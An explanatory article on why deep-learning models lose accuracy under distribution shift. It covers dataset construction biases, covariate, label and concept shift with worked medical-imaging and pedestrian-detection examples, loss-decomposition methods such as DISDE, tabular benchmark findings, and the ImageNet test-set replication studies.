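# Why deep-learning models lose accuracy on new data and new tasks

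## Training data, test data and tasks

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are many-layered mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, into an answer. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which a training procedure sets from examples. Networks often score very well on data that resemble their training examples and noticeably worse when the hospital, the camera or the question changes. Failure at the same question on new inputs is one problem. Whether learning to answer one question helps or harms a network at another is a separate problem, with partly separate causes. Both depend on how the network is trained and how its builders check the result.

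### Fitting a network

Each training example is a pair. The input $x$ might be the pixel values of a chest X-ray, and the label $y$ is the answer that an annotator or a laboratory test supplied, say "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A network with parameters $w$ computes its own answer $f(x, w)$, usually as a probability for each permitted label. A loss function $L$ then scores the disagreement: the loss is near zero when the network puts high probability on the right label, and large when it puts high probability on a wrong one. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples small:

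$$E(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i, w)\big)$$

Training happens in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a new batch of examples, computes which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in that direction.

The procedure follows the principle of empirical risk minimisation. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991), set it out with three components: a generator that draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a supervisor that returns an output for each input according to a second fixed but unknown distribution, and a learning machine that can implement some set of functions. The goal is to minimise the expected loss over all the input-output pairs the generator and supervisor could produce. Because the distributions are unknown, nobody can compute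 this expected loss, so the learning machine minimises the average loss over the training set instead.

If every training input is unique, a model can reach perfect training accuracy by storing the examples and looking up their labels, but this doesn't help it label new inputs. Developers therefore set some examples aside for testing. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the data at random, fit the model on one part, and use the other part once to compare the model's predictions with the true labels. It gives a typical split of two thirds for training and one third for testing, or 80/20 or 90/10 when data are plentiful. Most projects also keep a third portion, the validation set, for monitoring training and choosing between designs.

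### What a good test score shows

The recipe depends on the assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next. "The same distribution" covers both how often each kind of input appears and how likely each label is for a given input.

If this assumption holds, a fixed model's test error estimates its error rate over the whole distribution. The test error is a sample average, since each test example is either an error or not. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows that the standard deviation of this estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ for $n$ test examples. This limit is one percentage point for 2,500 examples and half a point for 10,000. So if a network labels 92% of 10,000 test X-rays correctly, we can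 be roughly 95% confident, allowing two standard deviations either side, that it would label between 91% and 93% of further X-rays from the same process correctly.

Two common practices undermine even this claim. The first is putting X-rays of one patient in both the training and test sets. The examples are then not independent, and a network can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) lists this form of leakage among the field's recurrent errors. The second is reusing the test set. A builder who tests twenty models on it can't rule out that at least one got an inflated score by luck, and if the builder designs a model after seeing the previous model's score, the test set has already influenced the design.

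A clean score still has limits. It is an average, so 92% overall could mean 60% on a group that makes up one image in twenty and just under 94% on the rest. It doesn't show which properties of the image the network used. It also applies to only one distribution. If the model is used on images from a different distribution, Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that we can't conclude anything about its accuracy there without some further assumption about how the two distributions are related.

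### Prepared data

The people who made the dataset shaped "the distribution" through a particular series of decisions, most of them sensible, so the score applies to the result of those decisions rather than to chest X-rays in general.

People who build a dataset first decide whom to include. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives the example of skin-lesion images labelled with biopsy results. Doctors order a biopsy only when a lesion looks suspicious, so the dataset leaves out most of the harmless-looking lesions that a clinic sees. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a cruder selection error by a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. Any sign of age in the blood would then separate the sick from the healthy about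 as well as signs of the disease.

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) converted several public chest X-ray collections to one format. They kept one frontal view per patient, cropped non-square images to a central square, shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels and rescaled the brightness values to a common range. These steps are standard practice, but they discard the side view, anything near the cropped edges and the finest detail.

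Cleaning removes images with noise, poor contrast or visible artefacts, but clinics will continue to produce such images. Excluding cases that are hard to label also makes a dataset easier, and it can change the mix of labels in a way that is easy to miss. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give the example of handwriting datasets whose makers discard illegible characters. People write some characters unclearly more often than others, so discarding the illegible ones changes the mix of characters in the dataset.

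Class balancing means evening out the number of examples per label, so that cases of a rare disease are not far outnumbered by healthy ones. Balancing a test set can change the measured accuracy even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 80% of patients without pneumonia. On a test set that is half pneumonia, its accuracy is 87.5%, and about 83% of its positive results are correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients have pneumonia, its accuracy is about 81%, and only one positive result in five is correct. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) counts accuracy among the widely used measures that depend on disease frequency.

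Annotation determines which answers count as correct. Labels may come from a laboratory test, a radiologist's reading, or software that extracts findings from written reports. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that such software can wrongly record a patient as negative when the report on a follow-up scan omits an already known finding. A network trained on such labels will tend to reproduce the labelling process, including its mistakes.

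A test split shares the training data's peculiarities because the dataset's makers select, crop, clean, balance and label the cases before dividing them at random. Castro and colleagues represent selection with an indicator $S$, which equals 1 for a case that enters the dataset. Both parts of a random split therefore follow $P(X, Y \mid S = 1)$, while cases in the clinic follow $P(X, Y)$.

In chest X-ray datasets, some images labelled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung) already show a chest drain, which is the treatment. In an extreme dataset where every positive image showed a drain and no negative image did, a network that detected drains could get the same test score as one that detected collapsed lungs. The drain detector would be useless for diagnosis, because a patient awaiting diagnosis has no drain yet. Telling the two networks apart would require images of untreated collapsed lungs,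 which the dataset lacks. A test split ten times larger would only measure the same scores more precisely. Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore ask for test data that match the population the model is meant for, and object to the usual practice of testing on a random subset of the training pool. Clinicians may not discover the problem quickly either, because images in routine use have no verified labels to compare the model's output against.

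### From hospital A to hospital B

Suppose hospital A builds a classifier that labels a single frontal chest X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. It is right on 92% of held-out images from hospital A. Hospital B wants to use it.

In the first case, A and B treat the same sort of patients and their radiologists apply the same criteria, but B's scanner comes from another manufacturer. *RadEdit* (2023) describes how different scanners and imaging protocols alter resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image. The same chest would therefore produce different pixel values at B, although the scanner does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia.

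In another case, B has the same scanner as A, but its patients are older, more of them have other lung conditions, and fewer have pneumonia. The question is still the same, and any single image from B could have come from A, but the mix of images and the share of "yes" answers are different.

Both are changes of domain, a domain being a setting that produces data in a characteristic way. Hospital A, which supplied the training data, is the source domain, and hospital B, where the model is used, is the target domain. The source and target can also be two time periods or two mobile devices, as in the example in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) of a system that uses Wi-Fi signals to locate a person indoors.

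Moving a model to a new dataset usually changes several things at once. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, two large public X-ray collections that researchers often use as source and target, come from different hospitals and differ in equipment and patients, according to *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022). A method that compensates for a new scanner can fail when the frequency of disease has changed, so *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) argues for identifying the kind of shift before correcting for it.

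The last change keeps the same images from hospital A but asks a different question about them, such as "does this image show a collapsed lung?" or "how severe is the pneumonia, from 0 to 3?" The domain is the same because the images are the same, but the task is different. A task is the question a model must answer about its input, together with the set of permitted answers. The 92% does not apply to the new question. The classifier has no output for it, and hospital A will need new labels for its old images.

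One way to tell a change in data from a change in task is to imagine an expert who answers hospital A's original question perfectly. The expert's answers would still be what hospital B wants if only the scanner or the patients were different, but not if B were asking a different question.

Some changes fall between new data and a new task. Two hospitals may both use the label "pneumonia" while their radiologists apply different criteria for it. Cohen and colleagues suggest treating each output as defined by its training data, so that a model trained on the NIH collection predicts "NIH Pneumonia" rather than pneumonia as such. Pan and Yang define a domain as the space of possible inputs and the distribution $P(X)$, and a task as the set of labels and the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ between input and label, so they would call a stricter radiologist's labelling a new task. On the narrower meaning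 of task given above, the two hospitals share a question and a set of answers, and their disagreement is a kind of distribution shift. The narrower meaning has a practical advantage because staff at hospital B would see the same tool giving wrong answers, and it groups the problem with other failures of that sort.

### Representation, pretraining and fine-tuning

A network trained for one task can sometimes be reused for another, because most of its computation happens before the final layer. In one of the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, the earlier layers turn each X-ray into a list of 1,024 numbers called the representation, which is the network's internal description of the image. The final layer has a separate set of weights for each output. For each output, it multiplies the 1,024 numbers by the corresponding weights, adds up the products and converts the sum to a value between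 0 and 1. The network has 90 outputs, one for each of 18 findings in each of five datasets, and computes them all from the same representation.

A new task on the same images may therefore need only new weights in the final layer, provided the representation still contains the relevant information. A network trained only on pneumonia may not retain what it needs to detect a collapsed lung, because its training does not require it to preserve the faint line that marks the lung's edge.

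In pretraining, a model is first trained on a large and varied dataset, such as millions of everyday photographs, to try to obtain a widely useful representation. Fine-tuning then continues training from those parameters on data for a particular task. Typically the builder replaces the final layer with one that fits the new answers, then uses the same loss-minimising procedure to adjust either all the parameters or only those in the last few layers. This approach is most attractive when labelled data are scarce. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Methods on Osteoporosis Classification with Radiographs* explains that it is attractive for X-rays because medical image datasets tend to hold hundreds to thousands of images, while collections of natural photographs hold millions.

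Developers use fine-tuning to adapt a model to a new domain, a new task, or both. Hospital B could adapt Hospital A's pneumonia classifier to a new domain by fine-tuning it on B's own images, labelled for pneumonia. If Hospital A wanted the classifier to detect collapsed lungs, a new task, it could fine-tune it on its existing images with collapsed-lung labels. Fine-tuning a network trained on everyday photographs to diagnose chest X-rays changes both the domain and the task.

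## Three kinds of distribution shift

The right remedy for a loss of accuracy at hospital B depends on what changed there. Reweighting old data can compensate for a change in patients, for example, and does nothing about a radiologist who labels the same images differently. Researchers usually sort such changes by asking which part of the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ has changed, where $P(X,Y)$ is the probability of meeting input $X$ together with answer $Y$. It factors in two ways:

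$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The first product describes how often each input appears and how likely each answer is for that input. The second describes how often each answer occurs and what the inputs with that answer look like.

Covariate shift means that $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Label shift means that $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Concept shift means that $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

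These definitions overlap. If pneumonia becomes rarer, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is less likely to be pneumonia, so label shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too. "Concept shift" is most useful for changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ that a change in $P(Y)$ alone can't explain. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use "label shift" more broadly, for any change in $P(Y)$, whatever else changes with it, and acknowledge that this stretches the term.

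Which factor stays fixed often depends on the causal relationships in the data. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider an unobserved variable $U$ whose distribution differs between domains. If $U$ directly affects only the inputs, and the inputs determine the answer, the result is pure covariate shift. If $U$ directly affects only the answer, and the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces marks on an X-ray, the result is pure label shift. If $U$ directly affects both, every factor can change at once.

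### Covariate shift and importance weights

Suppose a network that detects pedestrians is right on 95% of day images and 70% of night images. Its builders tested it on a set with 90% day images and 10% night images, so its overall accuracy was $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 70 = 92.5\%$. If a customer then uses it on an even mix of day and night images, overall accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though its accuracy on each kind of image hasn't changed.

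The builders could have predicted this figure without any labels from the customer. Write $P$ for the source distribution, $Q$ for the target distribution and $R(x)$ for the average loss on input $x$. Under covariate shift $R(x)$ is the same in both domains, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \sum_x Q(x)\,R(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,R(x)$$

The ratio $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ is the importance weight. If day images look alike in both domains and so do night images, the weight is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for a day image and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for a night image. In a source test set of 1,000 images, weighting makes the 900 day images count as 500 and the 100 night images count as 500, which gives an accuracy of 82.5%. The builders could also use these weights in training by multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

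The weighted estimate is less precise, because half of it rests on only 100 night images. If each image's result has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average over $n$ target images has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w_i)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.56^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

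So the 1,000 source images are about as useful as 360 images from the customer. If the source data had even fewer night images, that number would fall sharply, and if it had none, the weight would be undefined.

For real images, nobody can write down $Q(x)/P(x)$ directly. A common solution is to train a second classifier, on equal numbers of unlabelled source and target inputs, to tell which domain an input came from. If this classifier assigns probability $\pi(x)$ to the target domain, the weight is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$. In the example, 1,000 images from each domain would include 500 target and 100 source night images, so $\pi$ is $5/6$ for night images and their weight is again 5.

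Reweighting can raise accuracy when a group is under-represented in the training data, but new data are needed when the group is absent. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained models on census data to predict whether a person has a job. When the training data included all ages but over-represented people aged 25 or under, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, there were no older people to reweight, but collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

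### Label shift and corrected probabilities

A test that detects 90% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy ones (its specificity) is 90% accurate at any prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would therefore miss a fall in prevalence. But positive results become less reliable as prevalence falls, as they did when the pneumonia classifier was used outside its balanced test set. At 50% prevalence, 90% of positive results are correct. At 5%, 1,000 patients produce 45 true positives and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct.

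If the model outputs probabilities, its users can correct them without retraining. Bayes' rule gives $P(x\mid y) = P(y\mid x)P(x)/P(y)$. Under label shift the target domain has the same $P(x\mid y)$, so multiplying by the new prevalence $Q(y)$ and dropping the factors that do not depend on $y$ leaves

$$Q(y\mid x) \propto P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

If a patient's probability of disease was 0.9 at the old prevalence, the correction multiplies 0.9 by $0.05/0.5$ and the remaining 0.1 by $0.95/0.5$, which gives 0.09 and 0.19. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a disease probability of 0.32, which agrees with the count above. Disease is more likely than not at the new clinic only if the original output exceeds 0.95. The correction assumes that the original probabilities were sound, meaning that about 90% of source patients with an output of 0.9 were ill.

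It also needs the target prevalence, which a clinic can estimate from unlabelled results. If the prevalence is $q$, the expected share of positive results $r$ is

$$r = q \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-q)(1-\text{specificity})$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{r - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

At the new clinic, 14% of results are positive, so $q = (0.14 - 0.10)/0.8 = 5\%$. With more than two possible answers, the same method gives a set of linear equations with one unknown frequency per answer. The estimate is noisier than the raw share of positives. With 1,000 patients, two standard deviations are about 2.7 percentage points, which is large compared with a prevalence of 5%. If the test is no better than chance, the denominator is zero and the results carry no information about prevalence.

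### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift

Unlabelled inputs from hospital B are samples from $Q(X)$ and are compatible with any $Q(Y\mid X)$. Suppose B's X-rays follow the same distribution as A's, but B's radiologists label only larger shadows as pneumonia. The network's representations, predictions and confidence depend only on the image, so they have the same distribution at both hospitals. If B's radiologists reversed every label, accuracy would fall from 92% to 8%, but nothing computed from the images would change.

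Although label shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$, the clinic in the last example could estimate prevalence without target labels because it assumed that $P(X\mid Y)$ had not changed. Without an assumption of that kind, someone has to label target data.

A modest number of labels can help a lot if the change involves few variables. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) keep the source model fixed and use labelled target data to fit a correction that depends on as few input variables as possible. The variables in the correction are candidates for what changed. In COVID-19 records, they found that respiratory failure was less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared, which is consistent with the medical literature.

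### Cases that do not fit neatly

The kind of shift depends on which variables the dataset records. Suppose that in each of two states, 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs, but graduates make up 20% of 40-year-olds in one state and 50% in the other. A dataset with both age and education shows covariate shift, because the states differ in their mix of people but not in the chance that a person of a given age and education has a job. If the dataset omits education, the same difference looks like concept shift, because a 40-year-old has a 64% chance of having a job in the first state and a 70% chance in the second.

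Cai and colleagues reproduced this case with real data. They trained a model to predict employment from West Virginia census records without the education column, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

A hidden variable can reverse the apparent relationship between input and answer. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, $Y$ rose with $X$ within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data showed $Y$ falling as $X$ rose. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden one improved predictions in new domains.

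Hospital B's scanner changes what a pneumonia image looks like, $P(X\mid Y)$, but not how many patients have pneumonia, so $P(Y)$ stays the same. Reddy and colleagues call this a conditional covariate shift. If a given image supports the same diagnosis whichever scanner produced it, $P(Y\mid X)$ also stays the same, and the change counts as ordinary covariate shift too. But if B's scanner is blurrier and makes healthy blood vessels show up as faint patches, a faint patch is much weaker evidence of pneumonia at B than at A. $P(Y\mid X)$ has then changed as well, even though radiologists are using the same criteria.

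Treating a scanner change as label shift can do harm. If the new scanner lowers the specificity of the earlier test from 90% to 80% while prevalence stays at 5%, the share of positive results rises to 23.5%. The formula with the old specificity then gives a prevalence of about 17%, and the clinic would raise every patient's estimated probability of disease because of a fault in its images.

### Splitting a measured loss

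Once a hospital has some labelled target data, it can try to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy each change caused. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple approach that changes one factor at a time. It first replaces the source inputs with the target inputs, then replaces the source $P(Y\mid X)$ with the target one. This is difficult because the first step requires the model's expected loss on target inputs under the source $P(Y\mid X)$, and some of those inputs may never occur in the source.

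Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE (short for Distribution Shift Decomposition), compares the two relationships only on inputs common to both domains. It defines a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, where $p$ and $q$ are the source and target densities. This is large only where both densities are large. With $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$ in the source and target, the total increase in loss is

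$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{due to } X} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{due to } Y \text{ given } X} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{due to } X}$$

The first term is large when inputs that were already hard in the source are more common in the target. The middle term measures the effect of changing only the relationship between input and answer, with the inputs held fixed. The last term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate the averages over $S$, Cai and colleagues train a domain classifier and weight each example by the probability that it came from the other domain, after adjusting for unequal sample sizes.

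In the pedestrian example, $S$ is about 79% day images, and accuracy on it would be about 89.9%, so the ten-point loss divides into terms of 2.6, 0 and 7.4 points. How the loss is split between the two $X$ terms depends on the choice of $S$, and Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into that split.

For West Virginia and Maryland, the three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points, with standard errors of roughly one point or less. Most of the loss came from the second term, the change in $Y$ given $X$, as expected, because Cai and colleagues had removed the education column. When they trained only on people aged 25 or under, the last term accounted for 17.21 points and the other two were close to zero.

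DISDE needs labels from both domains and some overlap between their inputs. It can't identify why $P(Y\mid X)$ changed, because a missing variable and a new labelling rule would both appear in the middle term. It also explains only the average loss, whereas the method of Singh and colleagues searches first for groups with much larger losses and then for the variables responsible.

### What studies of tabular data have found

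Most evidence on how often each kind of shift occurs comes from tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a variable. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the WhyShift study, which applied DISDE to census and traffic data. Its main examples use XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| What the model predicts | Source and target | Accuracy loss (points) | Share due to Y given X |
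|---|---|---:|---:|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
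| Income of at least $50,000 | Californians, mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case to obtain a covariate shift. For the 169 pairs of domains with losses above eight points, they attribute most of the loss to changes in $Y$ given $X$ in 80% of pairs, or 87.2% according to another passage of the paper. Both figures are high, but Liu and colleagues selected these pairs for their large losses.

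Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause the shifts in $Y$ given $X$. Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The accuracy loss from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable gave no significant improvement for South Dakota, so which variable helps depends on the target. They expect strong shifts in $Y$ given $X$ to be rarer in images and text, because the input usually contains most of what the annotator used to choose the label. Their percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to X-rays.

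The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Shifts in $Y$ given $X$ were still the most common. Algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust objective.

Gardner and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with WhyShift's but is compatible with it. Over 15 prediction tasks, their baseline models lost between 1.25 and 34.49 points of accuracy, and the size of the loss was closely related to the change in $P(Y)$. But they define label shift broadly enough to include a concept shift that makes "yes" more common, and they did not set out to separate the causes.

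More recent studies test tabular foundation models, networks pretrained on a very large number of tables. The best known, TabPFN, takes a labelled training table and some unlabelled rows as a single input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine shifted datasets. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both concept and covariate shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. TabPFN v2's average rank was 4.25 out of seven, against 2.25 for XGBoost and 2.00 for CatBoost, another tree method. Nine datasets are too few to show whether XGBoost's lead changed because of the kind of shift or because of some other difference between the datasets.

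Newer versions still have this problem. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including four versions of TabPFN up to v3, on three of Gardner and colleagues' tasks. They report losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They conclude that every model loses performance, although they also report a few small gains.

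One of the three tasks, predicting loan repayment, is an example of label shift in their study. Pure label shift cannot change ROC-AUC, because the measure compares positive cases with negative ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. The drop in ROC-AUC on this task therefore implies that $P(X\mid Y)$ changed too, which is unsurprising, since Gardner and colleagues divided the borrowers by estimated credit risk. Their baseline lost 22.58 points of accuracy on the same task. The models differ, but the contrast would make sense if the ranking of borrowers stayed largely intact and much of the accuracy loss came from a decision threshold that no longer suited the new repayment rate.

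TabPFN's designers pretrain it on synthetic tables whose labelled and unlabelled rows come from the same process, so this training doesn't prepare it for a shift between them. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a variant pretrained on drifting data, but every shift that had been harmful remained harmful. They instead propose an alarm that briefly fine-tunes the model's last stage to stay correct on some labelled source rows while contradicting its earlier predictions on a new unlabelled batch. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the source, so an unusually low final loss on the labelled rows suggests a shift.

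On 14 datasets, the alarm detected harmful shifts as well as or better than 15 existing detectors. Nguyen and colleagues prove an upper limit on its false-alarm rate when its settings are fixed in advance. Their proof that it detects shifts covers only extreme ones, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's condition. Without target labels, no method can detect a shift that changes only $P(Y\mid X)$ and leaves $P(X)$ the same, so on such a shift the alarm will sound no more often than on ordinary source data.

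## Accuracy losses on new datasets, hospitals and scanners

Image classifiers lose accuracy on new data even when researchers try hard to collect the new images in exactly the same way as the old ones. One might expect them to lose less accuracy than models of census tables do, because a photograph or an X-ray usually contains most of the information the annotator used to choose the label.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

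ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them animal species. For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on the same held-out part of it. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. They searched the photo-sharing website Flickr for each class and kept only photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at grids of 48 images for one class and selected the ones that showed it.

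At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is the image's selection frequency. The grids also contained some of the original test images, so Recht and colleagues could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they drew ten new images with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals, checked the labels by hand and replaced the mistakes. This gave them 10,000 test images.

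Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues also reported a more lenient score, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. On that score, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the winning entry in ImageNet's 2013 competition. The ranking of the models barely changed. The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images, produced losses of 3 to 15 points.

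To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set and $S'$ the new one, and let $D$ and $D'$ be the distributions they came from. For a model with accuracy $A$,

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{overfitting to old test images}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{change of distribution}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

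Chance can't account for much, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point either way.

Overfitting was the usual suspected cause, but Recht and colleagues rejected it as the main one because improvements on the old test sets grew on the new ones. Each extra point on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same images, so the newest models' scores might have depended partly on quirks of those images. If so, improvements should have shrunk on the new sets. Their results don't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same number of points.

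The remaining explanation was a difference in distribution, and a further experiment showed how sensitive accuracy is to it. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, using stricter rules for selection frequency. On the first new test set, where selection frequency averaged 0.73, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original. On the set averaging 0.85, it was only 3.2 points lower. On the set of the ten most-selected images per class, which averaged 0.93, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets had correct labels, so the selection rule, which most dataset builders would regard as a detail, changed accuracy by about 14 points.

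### Noise in the choice of new images

Models did much worse on the first new test set even though it was meant to match the original in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the loss to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out the less recognisable images, but the Flickr search results still contained them. If eight out of ten workers select a Flickr image, that score is therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same score for an ImageNet image.

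Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which true selection frequencies $s$ follow a $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a $\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1.) If $n$ workers rate each image, matching on their ratings produces a new test set with the distribution

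$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the new set is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr in terms of recognisability. Hiring more workers reduces the Flickr share but never eliminates it.

They then had 40 workers rate images from both test sets. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The higher overall level probably reflects better pay and screening of workers, but the order of the two sets also reversed. The original raw data gave further evidence that noise was responsible, because the accuracy loss grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

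To correct the loss, they reweighted the new images to match the original selection frequencies, much as the pedestrian detector's builders did with day and night images. Using the 40 workers' ratings directly reduced the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7, but those ratings are still slightly noisy. A standard correction, which estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one rating at a time, reduced the loss to 4.6 points. Their main estimate, from a fitted model of the true selection frequencies, is 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

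So about 8 of the 11.7 points came from a test set that was harder than its builders intended. Classifiers do worse on images that fewer people recognise, and a user with many such images would see a similar loss. But the reported drop of 11 to 14 points overstates how much accuracy a model loses on a faithful copy of ImageNet. After the correction, each point gained on the old test set corresponds to a gain of 1.01 points (± 0.09) on the new one. This weakens one argument against overfitting, because newer models no longer have a clear extra advantage on new images, though there is still no sign that their gains shrink. Engstrom and colleagues could not divide the last 3.6 points between overfitting, a change of distribution and biases they hadn't modelled.

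### Telling datasets apart

Another way to look for differences between datasets is to train a network to identify which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros introduced this test, "Name That Dataset", in 2011, and found that the image classifiers of the time did well at it. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with much larger and more varied datasets built for pretraining. A network trained on a million images from each of three datasets, YFCC, CC and DataComp, identified the source of unseen images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

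The network could not have done this by memorising images, because the test images were new. As a check, Liu and He randomly divided a single collection into several pretend datasets. A network could then succeed only by memorising which image belonged where, and the task quickly became intractable as they added images. With real datasets, more training images improved accuracy on new images. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy on the original three collections.

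Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. The four lowest scores, all below 73%, came from the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION. Both take their images from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, while YFCC, for example, comes from Flickr. This suggests that the network relied heavily on differences in where the images came from, although the collections also differ in how their makers filtered them.

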